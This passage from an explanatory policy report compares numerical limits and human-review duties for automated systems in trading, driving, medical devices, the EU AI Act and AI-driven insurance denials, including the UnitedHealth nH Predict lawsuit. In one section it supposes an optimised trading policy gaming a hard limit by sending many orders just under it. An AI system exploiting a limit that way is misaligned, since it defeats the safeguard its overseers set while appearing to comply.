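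In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on the families' request for documents in its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that the order granted six of the seven categories of request in whole or in part. Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* adds that UnitedHealth must disclose records on whether it designed the technology to override doctors' judgement.

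The case was still at an early stage in August 2026, and no court had decided whether the 1% goal existed or whether it shortened anyone's care. The evidence is therefore much weaker than in the other three cases, where investigators had already established the main facts. In May, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until 14 September to submit expert evidence for treating the case as a class action, which would cover other patients as well. In August, the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a filed-rate defence, which generally prevents customers from suing over prices filed with a regulator. The families want to recover part of the premiums they paid, and in *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) they objected that UnitedHealth could have raised the defence months earlier.

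### From trading software to learned systems

The mistyped basket at Citigroup was more than 7,000 times too large, so almost any limit on the total would have caught it. An optimised policy may make a different kind of error, settling just inside whatever limit its designers set. With a hard limit of $4 billion per basket, a trading policy that earned a higher score for selling more could send ten baskets of $3.9 billion each. A limit loose enough to allow all normal trades therefore protects well against typing errors but may do little to constrain an optimised policy.

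Learned systems also need limits on totals. Citigroup had hard limits on each stock but not on the basket, and MCAS had a limit on each movement but not on the total. A learned agent that takes many small actions creates the same problem. The failures of human response could also recur with learned systems, because they didn't depend on how the software produced its outputs. An email about a learned system's unusual output is no use if nobody reads it, as happened with 97 emails at Knight.

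### Why the cases give no failure rate

Case reports can show that a kind of failure is possible and how it happened, but not how often it happens. When a hard limit stops a mistyped order, the trader corrects the number and nobody writes a report. If basket limits across all banks stopped 999 mistyped orders in a year and missed one, the public record would contain one report, the same as if they had stopped one and missed one. The failure rate would be 1 in 1,000 in the first case and 1 in 2 in the second.

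The failures that become public are also unrepresentative. Citigroup's faulty basket of November 2020 caused only a minor loss, and it appears in a regulator's notice because a far larger mistake followed 18 months later. Most small failures are not followed by a larger one. A failure that spreads small harms over many people, as the families allege in the nH Predict case, may take years to attract attention, whereas a crash or a sudden market fall attracts it immediately.

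Investigators usually look for the limit that would have prevented the accident, and give less attention to the losses it would have caused. The FCA says that a hard limit on the basket would have stopped the Citigroup error, and the arithmetic strongly supports this. But the FCA gives no figure for how often the New York desk's limit blocked correct trades. A firm with a tight limit might have avoided the accident but lost more money from blocked trades than the accident would have cost.

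To estimate a failure rate, a firm would need to record every output that its limit stopped and check which were mistakes, as the Bogotá hospital could have done with its 5,589 blocked doses. It would also need to check a random sample of the outputs that raised no alarm, to find mistakes that passed the limit without causing visible harm.

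## Limits and review duties in law

To prevent failures like these, lawmakers can set a numerical limit, require each firm to set its own, or require a person to decide. Most of the rules below do one of these. Some predate learned systems, but all now apply to software that acts by itself.

| Rule | Who sets the limit | What sets it off | What follows | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
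| US price bands | Exchanges, with the regulator's approval | A share price too far from its recent average | A five-minute pause in trading | In force, with overnight bands due to start on 6 December |
| UN Regulation 157, lane keeping | The regulation | A crash that a modelled driver would avoid | The vehicle type fails | In force |
| Draft UN Regulation 185, automated driving | The maker, which must justify its comparison | Worse driving than a competent human's | The vehicle type fails | Open to objections until the end of January 2027 |
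| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Each broker | An order above the broker's own limits | The order is blocked | In force |
| FDA change control plans | The device maker, with FDA approval | A change outside the plan | A new submission | In use |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Nobody | Nothing specific | A person must be able to step in | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US state laws on coverage | Nobody | A denial of care | A clinician decides | In force in some states |

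### Price bands on US shares

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, a study by SEC staff (Moise and Flaherty, 2017), reports that in 20 minutes more than 300 securities traded at prices at least 60% away from their prices just before. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades. They then introduced pauses for single stocks, and from April 2013 replaced these with price bands.

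The exchanges run the bands under the LULD Plan, short for limit up-limit down. The reference price is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. It changes only when the new average is at least 1% away from the old one. The width of the band depends on the share's previous closing price:

| Previous closing price | Large companies and busy funds | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
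| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less | The same |

The widths double in the last 25 minutes of the day for large companies and for other shares priced at $3 or less.

If a large company's shares have a reference price of $25, nobody may trade them below $23.75 or above $26.25. If the lowest price that any seller offers falls to $23.75, a 15-second *limit state* begins. Trading continues if buyers take those offers or sellers withdraw them within those 15 seconds. Otherwise the exchange pauses trading for five minutes. Traders can still enter and cancel orders during the pause, so in effect they review the price together.

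The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, or about one pause for every nine limit states. The short automatic delay of a limit state therefore resolved most cases without the longer delay of a pause.

Because the reference follows the price, the bands limit how fast a share's price moves but not how far. Suppose a share falls steadily by 4% every five minutes. The five-minute average stays about 2% above the current price, and even with the delay in updating the reference, the price never reaches the 5% band. After an hour the share has lost 39% without a trading pause. The rule allows this deliberately because a share may fall for good reasons, but a hospital that copied the design for drug doses would allow the same drift.

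The reference stays fixed at night. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets bands for trading between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., based on the closing price and the last sale at 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20% below the lower of these two prices, and the upper band is 20% above the higher. If a share closes at $50 and its last sale at 7:45 p.m. is at $44, it can trade overnight between $35.20 and $60. For cheaper shares, a minimum width of $3 applies, so a $10 share can move by 30%.

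The exchange that lists a share may stop trading in it for the rest of the night if, for example, orders keep arriving outside the overnight bands, but reaching a band doesn't pause trading automatically. The exchanges chose 20% because private overnight trading venues already used it. They plan to collect data and then propose revised limits.

### What the bands changed

The evidence that the bands reduced mistaken trades is weak. Moise and Flaherty compared them with the earlier single-stock pauses, using cancelled trades as a stand-in for mistakes because their data didn't identify mistakes. Cancellations fell in the first phase, when the bands covered only large companies, but they also fell for shares without bands. In the second phase, when the bands covered everything, cancellations were more common than under the earlier pauses. Over the whole period, Moise and Flaherty found no reduction.

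Hughes, Ritter and Zhang, in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, studied large price moves that quickly reversed, which suggest that the price had been wrong. They found that these moves were rarer under the bands than before the exchanges had any pauses for single stocks. They also found some evidence that the bands did better than the earlier pauses, but this finding depended on the method.

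A change to the reference had a much clearer effect. If a share didn't trade in the opening auction, the plan originally set its first reference at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. If a small company closed at $12 and the only quotes the next morning were a bid of $10 and an offer of $30, the midpoint would be $20, and the 10% band would run from $18 to $22, excluding every sensible price. The plan now uses the previous close in such cases. Hughes, in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan*, found that pauses then fell by more than 75%. The amendment probably caused most of the fall, which was largest for smaller companies and in the first half-hour of trading, where a faulty opening reference would matter most. The SEC approved the change in April 2016, more than two and a half years after the bands began to cover the opening.

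Researchers disagree about whether trading pauses calm a market. In *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2017) compared 1,513 pauses on the Nasdaq exchange between 2010 and 2014 with similar price moves in the same shares before the exchanges had pauses. Pauses helped traders find a stable price and tended to break the price trend. But prices became more volatile, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened.

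Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, found the opposite on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, where pauses lowered volatility and narrowed the gap. They used the fact that Tokyo sets the limits in yen. If the limit is 30 yen for all shares priced between 1,000 and 1,500 yen, for example, a 1,000-yen share can move 3% before a pause, but a 1,500-yen share can move only 2%. Two shares with the same news can therefore differ in whether they pause because their prices differ.

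This is a better comparison than one between different years, because other things about the market may change from year to year. However, it measures the effect of a pause in a market that already has the rule, so it can't show how the rule's existence affects trading. Hautsch and Horvath found that traders began to act against a price move before any pause, apparently because they knew that a pause would protect them. Tokyo's pauses also differ from the US ones. They occur mostly at the morning opening and end as soon as new orders bring the price back into range. The benefits were smaller for volatile shares that had recently fallen, especially when the whole market was falling, which is when a regulator would most want them.

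The LULD Operating Committee, which represents the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, concluded from its 2025 figures that the bands needed no recalibration. Its report counts how often the bands took effect but doesn't estimate how many pauses stopped a wrong price. Like the override rates on infusion pumps, these counts can't show whether the limit is set correctly.

### A careful driver in numbers

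UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and brake a car within its lane while the driver does something else. It often sets numerical limits for foreseen situations. For example, the 2021 text, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, requires a minimum gap behind the car in front of 1.1 seconds at 10 km/h and 1.6 seconds (26.7 metres) at 60 km/h. In situations without a specific rule, the system must reduce risk at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could.

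An annex on critical traffic situations in a later United Nations edition turns that phrase into a model. In its original version, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge that there is a danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. If this driver would avoid a crash in a simulated situation, the automated system has to avoid it too.

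At 60 km/h, these figures mean that the car travels 19 metres before the brakes act and stops after about 42. Suppose the car in front changes lane and reveals a parked lorry. If the lorry is 50 metres away, the system must not hit it. If it is 30 metres away, the modelled driver would crash, so the system can hit the lorry and still pass the test, even though a system that started to brake after 0.2 seconds would stop in about 27 metres. A limit based on a human driver is therefore loose where machines are better than people.

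The original driver model either does nothing or brakes as hard as possible. Careful people often slow down a little when a neighbouring car starts to drift towards them, and critics argued that the model ignored this. The later edition added a second model that can brake gently in advance. Researchers have since applied both models to 38 near-crashes recorded in ordinary driving. The models behaved rather differently from the real drivers, and one model generally braked later than they did. The drivers in near-crashes all reacted in time, so this comparison probably makes the models look slower than they would against drivers in general.

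The newer UN rules for automated driving systems, which handle the whole driving task, drop the single driver model. Under the rules, which a UN forum agreed on in June, a system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). Makers must also have their safety management audited, use credible test environments and monitor their systems continuously after sale. A proposed change to the guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the competent driver as a general concept. A maker would explain how it applies the concept, and could compare its system with a driver model or with data on real drivers. The proposal favours no single approach.

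The regulation is not yet law. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft, numbered 185, on 30 July. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object.

### The argument over fixed numbers

The SEC argues that fixed overnight bands give investors the same protection on every trading venue. Hautsch and Horvath add that people can plan around a strict, publicly known trigger. A fixed number is also easy to test. Anyone with the trading records can check whether a trade took place outside a band, and two laboratories that run the UN driver model on the same situation should get the same answer. If one carmaker compares its system with a driver model and another uses crash statistics, a regulator can't easily tell which system is safer.

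However, people who plan around a limit can make it more likely to be reached. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam argued in 1994 that traders who expect a pause will rush to trade before it, which pushes the price towards the limit. Hautsch and Horvath interpret the extra volatility they found before pauses in this way. An optimised system could exploit a published limit more deliberately.

Numerical limits also go out of date. The 2021 table of following distances stopped at 60 km/h, then the highest speed the regulation allowed, and its writers had to extend it when they raised the speed limit to 130 km/h. The price bands are on their twenty-seventh amendment. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) made them permanent after a seven-year pilot, removed the wider bands in the first 15 minutes of trading, and added a procedure for periodic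 review. Periodic review is a reasonable remedy, but it works because exchanges can learn from millions of trades a day, and few other fields collect evidence as quickly.

A numerical limit also can't reflect context, which is why Kuitunen and colleagues set no hard limits for newborns in intensive care. The UN guidance similarly calls for carmakers to allow for differences between countries.

### Limits that firms choose

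The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, makes brokers responsible for the orders they send to exchanges. A broker must have controls that block orders above credit or capital thresholds it sets in advance, and orders that look mistaken in price or size. The rule doesn't specify the thresholds. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

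The SEC's market access rule lets each broker set its own thresholds. This suits a market in which one firm's usual order is worth $10,000 and another's is worth $50 million, since any single number would be useless for one of them. But a broker pays for every correct order it blocks, while other people bear part of the cost of a mistake, so it has some reason to set its thresholds high. A threshold also isn't enough if nothing enforces it, as at Knight Capital, which the SEC penalised under this rule.

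A maker that significantly changes a medical device must normally apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again, which is slow for software that the maker keeps retraining. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a maker can instead submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its original application and then make the changes the plan covers without applying again. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the plan is open to devices on all the FDA's main approval routes, and that duties on labelling and quality control still apply.

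A plan has three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA illustrated the idea with the example of software that monitors intensive care patients' heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen levels and raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing more real emergencies.

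In a hypothetical example, the approved version catches 90% of emergencies and raises ten false alarms per patient each day. The plan allows any retrained version that catches at least 88% and raises fewer false alarms.

| Retrained version | Emergencies caught | False alarms per day | What the maker may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91% | 6 | Release it |
| B | 86% | 3 | Not release it under the plan |
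| C | 91% | 6, and it can warn 15 minutes ahead | Apply to the FDA before promising early warnings |

Version C performs as well as A, but doctors would use it for something new. In the FDA's example, predicting instability in advance also goes beyond what the plan covers.

The plan limits results but not changes to the model, so Version A could disagree with the original about thousands of individual patients and still pass. It could also perform worse for a small group, such as premature babies, unless the plan requires separate tests for them. Small losses can also build up over several updates, as with reference resets, unless the maker tests every version against the originally approved one.

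The FDA first finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and replaced that version in August 2025. Like most FDA guidance, it doesn't bind makers. Its main advantage over the brokers' rule is that the regulator sees the number before anyone relies on it.

### A person and no number

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems that the law classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and access to essential services. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers should be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They should also remain aware of automation bias.

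Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not specify how to measure a system's departure from reference behaviour, set a threshold for it or define what triggers a review. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, and the provider works out what that means. A provider could comply by giving one person a stop button for a system that makes thousands of decisions an hour, if a regulator accepted that this person's oversight was effective. Utah's agreement with Doctronic, by contrast, sets the number of patients whose prescription renewals doctors must check.

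The closest the law comes to a numerical limit is a rule on systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera images. At least two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with an exception for some police and border uses. If each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, and their errors are independent, both will wrongly confirm 4% of them. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph tend to make the same mistakes, so the true share would be higher.

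Little evidence supports the requirement to stay aware of automation bias, since training didn't protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial from flawed advice.

None of these requirements applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

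US states have gone further with health insurance, requiring a clinician to decide when a program would refuse care but not when it would approve it. Suppose a program predicts that a patient needs 20 days of rehabilitation. It may approve 60 days, three times the usual stay, without human involvement, but if it would refuse the twentieth day, a clinician has to decide. This makes sense because an insurer that pays for too much care loses its own money and has good reason to check, whereas a wrong refusal harms the patient.

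The laws differ in how much they ask of the clinician:

- In Arizona, a licensed physician must carry out an "individual review" and use "independent medical judgment" before a denial, Fox News reported.
- Nebraska forbids insurers to use AI output as the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).
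- A draft of the law that Texas passed in 2025, published by the Texas Legislature (2025), requires a licensed physician, dentist or other provider to make the denial, and lets the state inspect an insurer's automated system at any time.

Seven more states passed such laws in 2026, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). Those in Washington, Iowa and Alabama are in force. Those in Colorado, Georgia and Utah take effect on 1 January 2027, and the one in Illinois takes effect a year later.

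Nebraska's wording is the easiest to satisfy formally, because a clinician who glances at the program's recommendation and agrees has arguably added a second basis for the decision. Arizona's requirement of independent judgement is stronger, but an inspector can't easily tell from a signature whether the physician exercised any. Suppose an insurer's program proposes 10,000 denials, of which 1,000 are wrong, and clinicians accept half of the wrong ones, as the nurses and doctors did in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment. The insurer would have a clinician's signature on every denial it issued, and 500 patients would wrongly go without care. A target like the one UnitedHealth's staff allegedly had for nH Predict could raise that number without breaking a rule that only requires a clinician to sign.

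These laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect. Maryland will have some data because, according to the American Medical Association, insurers there must report every quarter whether they used AI in making adverse decisions. Comparing refusals made with and without AI could show whether the software makes insurers stricter, if the two groups of patients are similar, but not which refusals were wrong. The share overturned on appeal would be a better guide to wrong refusals, though it leaves out patients who never appeal.
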